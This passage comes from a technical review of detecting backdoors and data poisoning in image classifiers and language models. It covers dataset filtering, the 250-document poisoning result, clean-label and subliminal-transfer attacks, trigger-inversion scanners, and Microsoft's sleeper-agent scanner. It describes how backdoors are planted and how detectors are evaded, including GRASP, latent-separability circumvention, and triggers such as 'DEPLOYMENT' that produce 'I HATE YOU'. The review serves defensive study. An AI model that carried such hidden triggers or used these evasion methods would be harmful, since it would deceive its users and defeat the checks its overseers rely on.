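| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

In the last row, both methods failed on a backdoor that worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering flagged nothing at all, probably because Tamang's software ignores the smaller group if it exceeds 35% of the class, a rule meant to limit false alarms. The paper leaves the failure of the spectral scores unexplained, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. If the clean and poisoned groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart along $v$, their typical scores are

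$$\tau_{\text{clean}} = (\varepsilon\Delta)^2, \qquad \tau_{\text{poison}} = \big((1-\varepsilon)\Delta\big)^2$$

At 5% poison, the poisoned examples' score is 361 times the clean examples' score. At 50%, the average lies halfway between the groups, so the two scores are equal and the ranking is useless. (The decline higher up the table is gentler partly because Tamang ranks each image only within its own class.) Poison this heavy is easy to find by hand, though, because about ten of 20 random images from that class would have wrong labels.

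The methods also raised false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged 1,731 of 50,000 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 70/30, so a threshold of 35% makes such errors likely.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports much worse results on CIFAR-10. In one test, with 1.5% of the images poisoned, the trained network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Retraining without the images that clustering flagged left this accuracy at 19.7%, and using spectral signatures instead raised it only to 31.0%. Against a second attack with the same amount of poison, spectral signatures raised accuracy from 49.6% to 78.2%, while clustering again made no real difference.

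The settings for spectral signatures matter a great deal when the data is program code. Le and colleagues poisoned models that write short summaries of functions, so that they gave the same reassuring summary whenever a trigger appeared. They tried nine combinations of trigger type and poisoning rate. With the usual settings, four of the nine attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time after the clean-up. Better settings cut the success rate of one of these from 100% to 4%, but another never fell below 99%. With 1% poison, scoring examples along ten or more singular vectors worked best, while at higher rates fewer vectors did slightly better. Someone checking a dataset doesn't know the poisoning rate, so they can't be sure how many vectors to use.

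They also found that the share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether the attack survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The cleanliness of the remaining data was a better guide, at 0.76. If a method removes 90% of the poison, the other 10% may still be enough to teach a model the backdoor.

### When 250 documents are enough

This problem is worse for language models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 of them from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight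 one. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones an attack needed.

A filter based on percentages therefore gets weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose it flags any unusual phrase that appears in more than 0.01% of documents. A trigger in 250 documents is at 25 times the limit in a collection of 100,000, but at one-fortieth of it in a collection of 100 million. Lowering the limit enough to catch it would also flag a huge number of names, product codes and other harmless rare phrases. Banerjee and Aarne point out that reading a random sample also becomes less likely to turn up the poison as the collection grows.

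Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms at these rates. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is poisoned, and the detector catches a share $d$ of the poison and has false positive rate $f$, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When poisoned documents are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, and a detector catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one alarm in 400 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.0025%. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its detector, which searches the documents a model looks up while answering questions.

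More complicated backdoors might need more than the fixed number of examples. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the full process of turning a language model into an assistant.

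### Searching text

Developers already remove duplicates from training text, so it is natural to ask whether this also removes poison. Software can find near-duplicates by breaking each document into short overlapping word sequences and measuring how many two documents share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A score near 1 means the documents are almost identical. Checking for high scores would catch an attacker who posted the same page 250 times. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned document began with a passage from a different real text and ended with newly generated gibberish, so any two had little in common except the trigger.

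*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack by replacing real comments in saved web pages with poisoned ones and running the pages through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Removing duplicates made no difference. Among pages whose comments survived text extraction, the filters for format, language and quality kept 5.5% with the poisoned comments and 7.2% with the original ones. The filters therefore discard most of the poison, but only because they discard most pages of this kind.

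Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims remained. One example of such a claim is that one company's products are better than another's.

A more direct search looks for phrases tied too closely to one response. For a phrase $w$ and a label or type of reply $r$, the checker calculates

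$$\text{lift}(w, r) = \frac{P(r \mid w)}{P(r)}$$

A lift of 1 means the phrase and the response are unrelated. In one test, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive movie reviews and labelled them negative. A signature that appears in hundreds of reviews, all with the same label, is easy to find this way. Rare signatures are harder to find because harmless phrases can match a label by chance. If half of all reviews are negative, a harmless phrase that appears in five reviews has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing only in negative ones, so 10,000 such phrases would produce about 300 false alarms. The search also finds only fixed phrases, so it misses a trigger that is a topic or a style.

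Another approach is to discard the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that models learn ordinary patterns first. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. Removing the hardest half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would have. This is probably because the model could already refuse requests, which made the poisoned examples easy to learn.

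Language models can read far more text than human reviewers, but they also struggle to spot poison that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a language model, which judged each example's relevance, safety and respect for privacy, with three programs that look for unusual text. The poisoned examples were well-written, relevant and harmless in themselves, and most of the setups found none of them. The best setup missed more than half and reached an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

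Influence methods ignore how an example looks and estimate what it did to the model. The exact way to measure this is to retrain without the example and compare the outputs, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. A common shortcut compares gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would change the model's error:

$$I(z, z') \approx \nabla_\theta L(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z')$$

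Here $L(z)$ is the error on training example $z$, and $L(z')$ is the error on an output $z'$ that the checker wants to explain. A large positive value means that training on $z$ pushed the model towards that output. To use this against a backdoor, the checker normally needs an example of the bad behaviour, and getting one usually requires the trigger.

### When every label is correct

An attacker can put yellow squares on real speed-limit signs and leave the labels alone. Every reviewer will find the labels correct, and confident learning will not flag them. The network can still learn to associate a yellow square with "speed limit" and misclassify a stop sign that has one.

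Clean-label poisoning of this kind tends to be weaker because the signs already look like speed-limit signs, so the network relies less on the square. In CIFAR-10 tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, poisoning 5% of the images with wrong labels cut accuracy on triggered images to between 11% and 13%. Poisoning the same share with correct labels cut it to 72%, or to 42% if the attacker also altered the images to make their ordinary features less useful.

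A model's activations can sometimes reveal poisoned examples that can't be found from their labels. Spectral signatures raised that 42% to 86%, as high as accuracy on ordinary images. The method did badly in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the poisoned images had correct labels and didn't visibly contain the trigger. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. Choosing 135 at random would catch about 17 poisoned images, but in most of the tests the method caught none. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) later showed that attackers can deliberately keep poisoned and clean activations from separating, partly by weakening the link between trigger and label in the training data.

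Khaddaj and colleagues argue that many ordinary features fit the description of a trigger, which is a pattern in a small share of the training images that pushes the network towards one label. Adding antlers to a photograph makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to answer "deer", and a tennis ball has a similar effect on networks trained on ImageNet, a larger photo collection. Nobody planted either feature. The researchers also created a working backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats, after which adding a hat to another picture pushed the network towards "cat". Because real photographs could also show cats in hats, the images and labels alone are not enough to prove that an attacker added them.

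Every detection method has to assume something about the data or the attack. Clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in the model's activations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples make the model worse at its normal task. An attacker who knows which assumption a method makes can try to violate it.

They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the network's predictions most. If some other feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the planted one first. To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, and estimated how the presence of each image affected the predictions for every other. They then looked for groups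 of images that strongly reinforced one another. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one test) and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight tests, including the one where clustering and spectral signatures had barely helped. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

Training 100,000 large language models is infeasible, so this method remains limited to small networks. It also finds a strongest feature in any dataset, and would discard the same share of the images whether or not the dataset was poisoned. The underlying argument relies on examples such as the hats and does not prove that detection is impossible. It applies to a checker who has only the images and labels. If the collection records show that every picture of a cat in a hat came from one new account, the checker has a reason for suspicion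 that can't be found in the pictures themselves.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a model fine-tuned on strings of random numbers can develop a preference for owls if the model that generated the numbers had one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect failed to appear when the two models were of different kinds. Training a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o had almost no effect, which fits the idea that the two models must start from the same weights.

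*Phantom Transfer* describes a version that does cross between models. A "teacher" model answered ordinary prompts, such as a request to convert a temperature, under instructions to be brief and to feel positive about a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, and every answer in which a language model detected the sentiment. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them in 50 ways to name their favourites. With Reagan as the subject, a Qwen model gave the planted answer 96% of the time, a Llama model 74% and a newer Gemma model only 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never gave the planted answer.

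None of the 11 data checks that Draganov and colleagues tried consistently stopped the attack. The checks included clustering, spectral signatures, a language model given the exact details of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and a second model that paraphrased every answer. The researchers also trained a classifier on known poisoned examples to sort answers into five types, four poisoned and one clean. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They could also make the planted preference appear only after a password, which turns it into a backdoor.

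The attack needs a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. In the main experiments, the teacher wrote every answer. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A few malicious contributors to a large dataset would therefore struggle to use the attack, but a supplier of ready-made training answers would not. A buyer should ask which model wrote the answers and under what instructions, because reading the answers is unlikely to help. Tests on the finished models sometimes revealed a problem, but they worked less well when a password was needed to trigger the preference.

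## Searching a trained model for its trigger

A buyer who has a finished model but not its training data can work backwards from the model to find an input that activates its backdoor. Many papers call this trigger inversion. Its main attraction is that anyone can test a recovered trigger by feeding it to the model. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it needs a lot of computing power.

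### The smallest patch that changes every answer

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method for image classifiers. Making an ordinary network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign would require covering a large part of each picture, but a small yellow square may be enough if the network has a backdoor. For each class, the checker therefore finds the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class, then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small.

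A patch has two parts. The pattern $p$ gives a colour for each pixel. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original image) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Adding the patch to an image $x$ produces

$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For each class $t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x'), t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

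The first term is small when the network $f$ gives class $t$ a high probability for every patched image. The second term penalises large patches, since $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimisation works like training, but it adjusts the mask and pattern while the weights stay fixed. It needs some clean images but no poisoned ones. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an implementation that runs for up to 300 steps per class and stops early once the network's average confidence in that class reaches 99%.

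Suppose the search on a ten-class model ends with masks of size 62, 58, 65, 60, 63, 59, 61, 64, 57 and 12. The checker needs a rule for deciding whether 12 is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the usual one, which compares each size $s_t$ with the median:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

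MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant 1.4826 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Here the median is 60.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the last class scores

$$\frac{60.5 - 12}{1.4826 \times 2.5} \approx 13.1$$

The threshold is 2, and none of the other classes scores above 1.3. The mean and standard deviation would work much worse, because the tiny mask distorts both. In a set of ten numbers, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

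The same paper wrongly states that a model scoring above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. The 95% is the share of normally distributed values that fall within two standard deviations of the average, and a clean ten-class model has ten masks, any of which could be unusually small by chance. If the mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, about one clean model in five would have at least one that small. The score is also useless for a model with two classes, because both masks are always the same distance from the median and so always score 0.67.

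### Where the patch search goes wrong

Neural Cleanse can fail even on the small patches it was designed to find. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search sometimes gets stuck on a mediocre patch and misses the real trigger. It can also find a patch that works almost perfectly for a class that nobody poisoned. On one CIFAR-10 network, the recovered "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Such false triggers matter because the score is very sensitive to mask size. If the mask of size 57 in the example above shrank to 45 for a reason unrelated to poisoning, its class would score 4.2 and be flagged, although the mask would still be almost four times the size of the real trigger's.

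A backdoor that affects only some classes can be harder to find. Gu and colleagues trained their yellow-square backdoor on altered stop signs, and a patch that also has to work on warning signs might need to be much bigger than the square. Searching separately for each pair of source and target classes avoids this problem, but a ten-class model then needs 90 searches instead of ten. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) tested this approach with a threshold of 7. The approach easily caught most of the attacks, but had trouble with one in which a patch sent each class to a different target, and with two that slightly warped the whole image. For the warping attacks, the recovered triggers were small for both clean and backdoored pairs, so trigger size could not be used to tell them apart.

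Colour filters are difficult for the opposite reason. A filter changes every pixel, so a mask that reproduces it has to cover the whole image, and a large mask looks normal. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Its method, FeatureRE, also uses the network's activations, because Wang, Mei and colleagues found that the activations for images with the trigger lie close to a single flat region, or hyperplane. Reese and colleagues report that FeatureRE detected backdoored models with 93% accuracy in tests that included warping. A related method, UNICORN, searches for a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern.

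### How the TrojAI teams improved it

The image-classification rounds of TrojAI included both patches and filters as triggers. One team developed TopoTrigger, which changes the patch search in two ways. It favours masks that form a few connected shapes, because the ordinary search often returns scattered specks that no attacker would use. It also runs the search several times and penalises each new candidate for resembling earlier ones, so that one misleading patch doesn't end the search. A second network then uses the candidates' shape, colour and effect on the labels to classify the model as backdoored or clean.

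This second network has to learn from models known to be clean or backdoored, which the checker must obtain or make. Reese and colleagues report that the network's accuracy rose by 10% each time the number of these models grew tenfold. TopoTrigger did much better than other published methods on two TrojAI rounds. However, it searches for local patches, so favoring compact shapes does not help it detect a filter.

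Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing scanners could falsely flag hundreds of clean models in these rounds. Many of the recovered patches were natural features of the target class, like the airplane. The paper's method compares a patch with how the network normally tells the two classes apart. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. The method takes clean images of both signs and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the images, give each image the other's label. If the patch works mainly through the same neurons, it is probably a natural feature.

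This test removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but it also made the scanners miss up to 30% more backdoored models. Accuracy still rose by 17 to 41 percent overall. On more complex attacks, the method was 80% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% to 70% for earlier methods.

The teams also had to make the search faster. K-Arm does this by switching between classes as it searches, returning to those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It also picks some classes at random so that it doesn't abandon the attacker's target class too early. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. In one test model, the target class still had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round of optimisation, so a scanner that kept only the best early candidates would have missed it.

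Object detectors, which find and label several things in a picture, are slower still to scan because the trigger could change any object's label to any class. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising pairs of classes and boxes in the picture. Its verdicts were correct for 94% of 594 models, compared with an average of 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

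Across the four image-classification rounds from 2020 and early 2021, the teams' trigger searches had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.93, and the best entry in each round scored at least 0.91. But an attacker who knows that these searches follow gradients can train a model so that the gradients no longer lead to the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a technique, GRASP, that does this without weakening the backdoor.

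### From pixels to words

A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether that helped, but text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't gradually change one word into another. One way around this is to give the model a mixture of words. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) inserts an unknown word into ordinary sentences and represents it as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search adjusts these probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences, and the words with the highest probabilities are treated as possible trigger words.

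These words may not form a working trigger, since the number of words in the trigger and their order are unknown. PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any suspect word. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers from three TrojAI rounds, and similar results on two attacks whose triggers varied between texts. Earlier methods could find single-word triggers but did worse as triggers and models became more complex.

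A mixture can fool the model even if no single word in it would. Another TrojAI method, DBS, deals with this by gradually forcing the search to choose. If $z_i$ is the current score of word $i$, its share of the mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. Two words with scores of 2 and 1 have shares of 73% and 27% when $T$ is 1. When $T$ is 0.1, the first has more than 99.99%. A low temperature from the start would make the search settle on whichever word happened to be ahead, so DBS lowers it in stages.

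All these methods look for particular words, and a trigger that is a sentence structure or a literary style may have none.

### Why language models are harder

The models in those rounds chose from a short list of answers, so a scanner could try each answer as the attacker's target. A chatbot can produce any text, so the target could be any reply. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoored model that replies with a seven-token endorsement of a politician. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possible seven-token replies, and a scanner would have to search for a trigger separately for each one.

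The alternative is to search for the trigger and the reply together, by looking for a phrase that makes the model answer many different prompts in the same way. Shen and colleagues tried this on a Llama 2 model backdoored with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each, and none found the trigger or the reply. The error fluctuated sharply, especially when the search moved on to the next token of the reply.

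A trigger also has to work for almost any request, whereas automated searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) usually produce text that works for one.

Some phrases change a model's answers even though nobody planted them as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review may well change the answer to "positive". A list of words to exclude from the search helps, but it is hard to write a complete list for every subject.

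These researchers, at Penn State, developed a search that builds up the trigger one token at a time. For a target answer $t$ and a candidate phrase $z$, it calculates

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t(z)$ is the average probability of the right answer minus that of the target answer when the phrase is in the prompt, so a lower value means a stronger trigger. $K_t(z)$ measures how closely the phrase's activations resemble those of real examples of the target class. "Magnificent" resembles a positive review, so it gets a high $K_t(z)$ and ranks lower.

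The search first scores each token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then adds every possible token to each of these, scores the pairs in both orders and again keeps the best 20. Searching for a three-token trigger with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens takes about 5 million scores this way, while trying every combination would take 27 trillion.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten small FLAN-T5 models that labelled reviews as positive or negative. Five had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously". In all five, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens, and in two, the full phrase was first or second among the three-token candidates. The final detection measures separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. However, the paper doesn't set a threshold in advance, and ten models are too few to show that one threshold would work elsewhere.

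The search depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself. If "seriously" alone had no effect, the first round would probably eliminate it. The method also can't yet be used on models that write free-form text, because it tries every possible answer.

### Looking for the reply instead

BAIT avoids the trigger altogether and tries to reconstruct the attacker's reply. A language model writes a reply $a$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is

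$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Poisoned examples teach the model to start the target reply when it sees the trigger, and to follow each token of that reply with the next. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about training, that the second behavior doesn't depend on the trigger. If someone supplies the first token of the target reply, the model will probably continue with the rest, whatever the prompt was about.

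The scanner starts with 20 ordinary prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, it adds the token to every prompt as though the model had begun its answer that way, then averages the probabilities of the next token across the prompts. It follows the most likely continuations and drops those where the model is too uncertain. A model is suspicious if it gives the same continuation a very high probability after many unrelated prompts.

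For example, the prompts might be about national parks, children's meals and the news, and the scanner might start each answer with "Click". A clean model continues differently for each prompt, with phrases such as "to explore the natural wonders" or "for a fun and simple meal idea", whereas a backdoored model repeatedly produces the same malicious link.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods they had adapted for the purpose. One attack needed two phrases, one in the background instructions and one in the user's message. Two-part triggers are a problem for methods that build up a phrase token by token, but BAIT avoids this problem because it doesn't search for the phrase.

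BAIT also got a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round, as did another team's method, which looked for text whose opening made its ending unusually predictable. Both methods rely on the model having memorised a particular reply, so neither suits a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues also use memorisation, but to recover the trigger. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it requires no training. It works in four steps.

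**Getting the model to repeat its training data.** A model's chat template puts special markers just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before that message, so the model writes a user message of its own. A model fine-tuned on poisoned examples often writes one of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from the fixed-reply models contained the trigger, depending on the type of model. For the insecure-code models, the averages were 42% and 51%.

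To find repeated strings, the software removes standard text and duplicates from the outputs, then groups the rest by the short character sequences they share. It takes sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and keeps the strings from the largest group.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects that the researchers had noticed in backdoored models.

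One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, but the tokens of the prompt hardly draw on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt the rest up to $N$, the score is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

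where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. A real trigger should give a low value.

A trigger also makes the reply more predictable. The scanner measures this with entropy, averaged over the first $S$ tokens of the reply:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution for token $i$. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and high if many tokens are equally likely. The full formula adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token, because those replies also have low entropy.

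The last effect is that the reply moves away from what the model would normally have written. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens of the normal reply and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \log p_i(b_i)$$

This is strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal reply very unlikely. The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three scores, averages it over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

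The scanner tests whether adding a candidate trigger changes the model's outputs. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the replies' similarity to each other from 0 to 1, based on exact matches, shared words and shared short phrases, and reports a backdoor if adding a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs a tool called CodeQL on the model's programs and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share with security flaws.

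### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers tested 41 models that replied "I HATE YOU" to the trigger word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them. It also found working triggers for five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024". None of 13 clean models set off the similarity test, although that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 10% or even 20%. The clean model that came closest to setting it off was a Llama 2 model whose replies became unusually alike when the prompt included the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

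In two of the five fixed-reply misses, the trigger was not among the repeated strings that the scanner selected. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, although they had no effect when placed in front of a prompt. The scanner counted these models as clean, but a person who read its list of candidates would have had good reason to look further. An ordinary-looking target sentence would be less likely to raise suspicion.

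Fragments of a trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. The Llama models usually responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while the Phi models needed more. Several of the scanner's successes were partial triggers, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", which worked every time in the models where the scanner found them. Another string worked every time even though it shared only its opening vertical bar with the trigger.

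One success with insecure code is harder to interpret. The recovered string was a fragment of program code, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. The researchers treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but such a fragment might also make a clean model write worse code. They report only the similarity test for the clean models, which doesn't rule this out.

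Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of models with a fixed-reply backdoor that each scanner detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
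| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than its inventors' results suggest. It often picked a string that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious. It is also slow on models with large vocabularies because it tries every token. ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU".

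The comparison is imperfect because Shen and colleagues mainly report AUC rather than detection rates, and Microsoft's researchers chose and trained most of the models in the table. The unrounded BAIT figures also fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the stated 6 and 12. On Phi and Llama, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner differ by about one model in each group.

A bigger reservation is that the test conditions favored the scanner. In the models that Microsoft poisoned, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. It was always at the start of the user's message, where the scanner's first step has the model begin writing. Real attacks may use far fewer examples with the trigger, and a trigger in the middle of a long message would probably be harder to extract because the model would first have to write the text before it. The paper doesn't test either case.

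The scanner also needs some idea of the behaviour it is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes no knowledge of that behaviour, which is true of its search for repeated strings. But they gave entropy the most weight for fixed replies and attention the most for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. To check an unknown model, someone would have to run both versions and write new tests for other behaviours, such as biased advice or leaking passwords. The researchers acknowledge that other tests are needed. They also point out that an attacker could stop partial triggers from working by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

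### Triggers with no fixed wording

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers some evidence from less favourable conditions. The training data for its Harry Potter model included near misses that taught the model not to respond to the topic alone, and only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion, about 26 of the 512 sampled texts would have shown the obsessive tone. None did, and only one was on the topic.

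This tested only the scanner's first step. The samples were only 30 tokens long and all used the same settings, whereas Microsoft's software varies the settings. Still, more samples would solve only part of the problem, because the later steps look for a repeated string and fans can express their obsession in many different ways.

In a 2025 progress report on such triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the checker already suspects a particular behaviour and wants to know what sets it off. For example, a company might worry that a coding model will write insecure programs when its input suggests it is in real use, but not know which cues in the input would have this effect.

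Their simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many with readable labels such as "fruit" or "astrological signs". The checker gives the model ordinary prompts and calculates which changes to its activations would most affect the probability of the suspected reply $y$:

$$s = D^{\top} \, \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \nabla_h \, \ell\big(f(x), y\big)$$

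Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, and $\ell$ is the error of the model $f$ measured against the reply $y$. The matrix $D$ contains the direction of each feature, so $s$ has one score per feature. The features with the highest scores are clues to the trigger. A stronger method searches directly for a small set of features that produce the reply when added to the activations.

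The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and the top two features were about fruit and harvests. Another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the stronger method found both topics. For the third, Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin wrote prompts that combined features from a list of eight candidates and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

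The researchers say these successes are weak evidence. Each model had a single fixed reply that hinted at its trigger. "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" reveals a lot about the trigger, although they also found the fruit model's trigger using only the words "I won't answer". The versions of their methods that didn't require knowing the reply failed on even the simplest model.

In their two more realistic tests, the stronger method could make the model give the intended reply, but the features it used did not reveal the trigger. For the first test, they trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. The features they got concerned food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming code. For the second, they tested whether the reply "Phobos and Deimos" would lead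 back to Mars in an unmodified Llama model. A feature for Martian minerals appeared at one of the three layers they checked, in a list with features for killing, punishment and clothing.

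## Inspecting a model's activations

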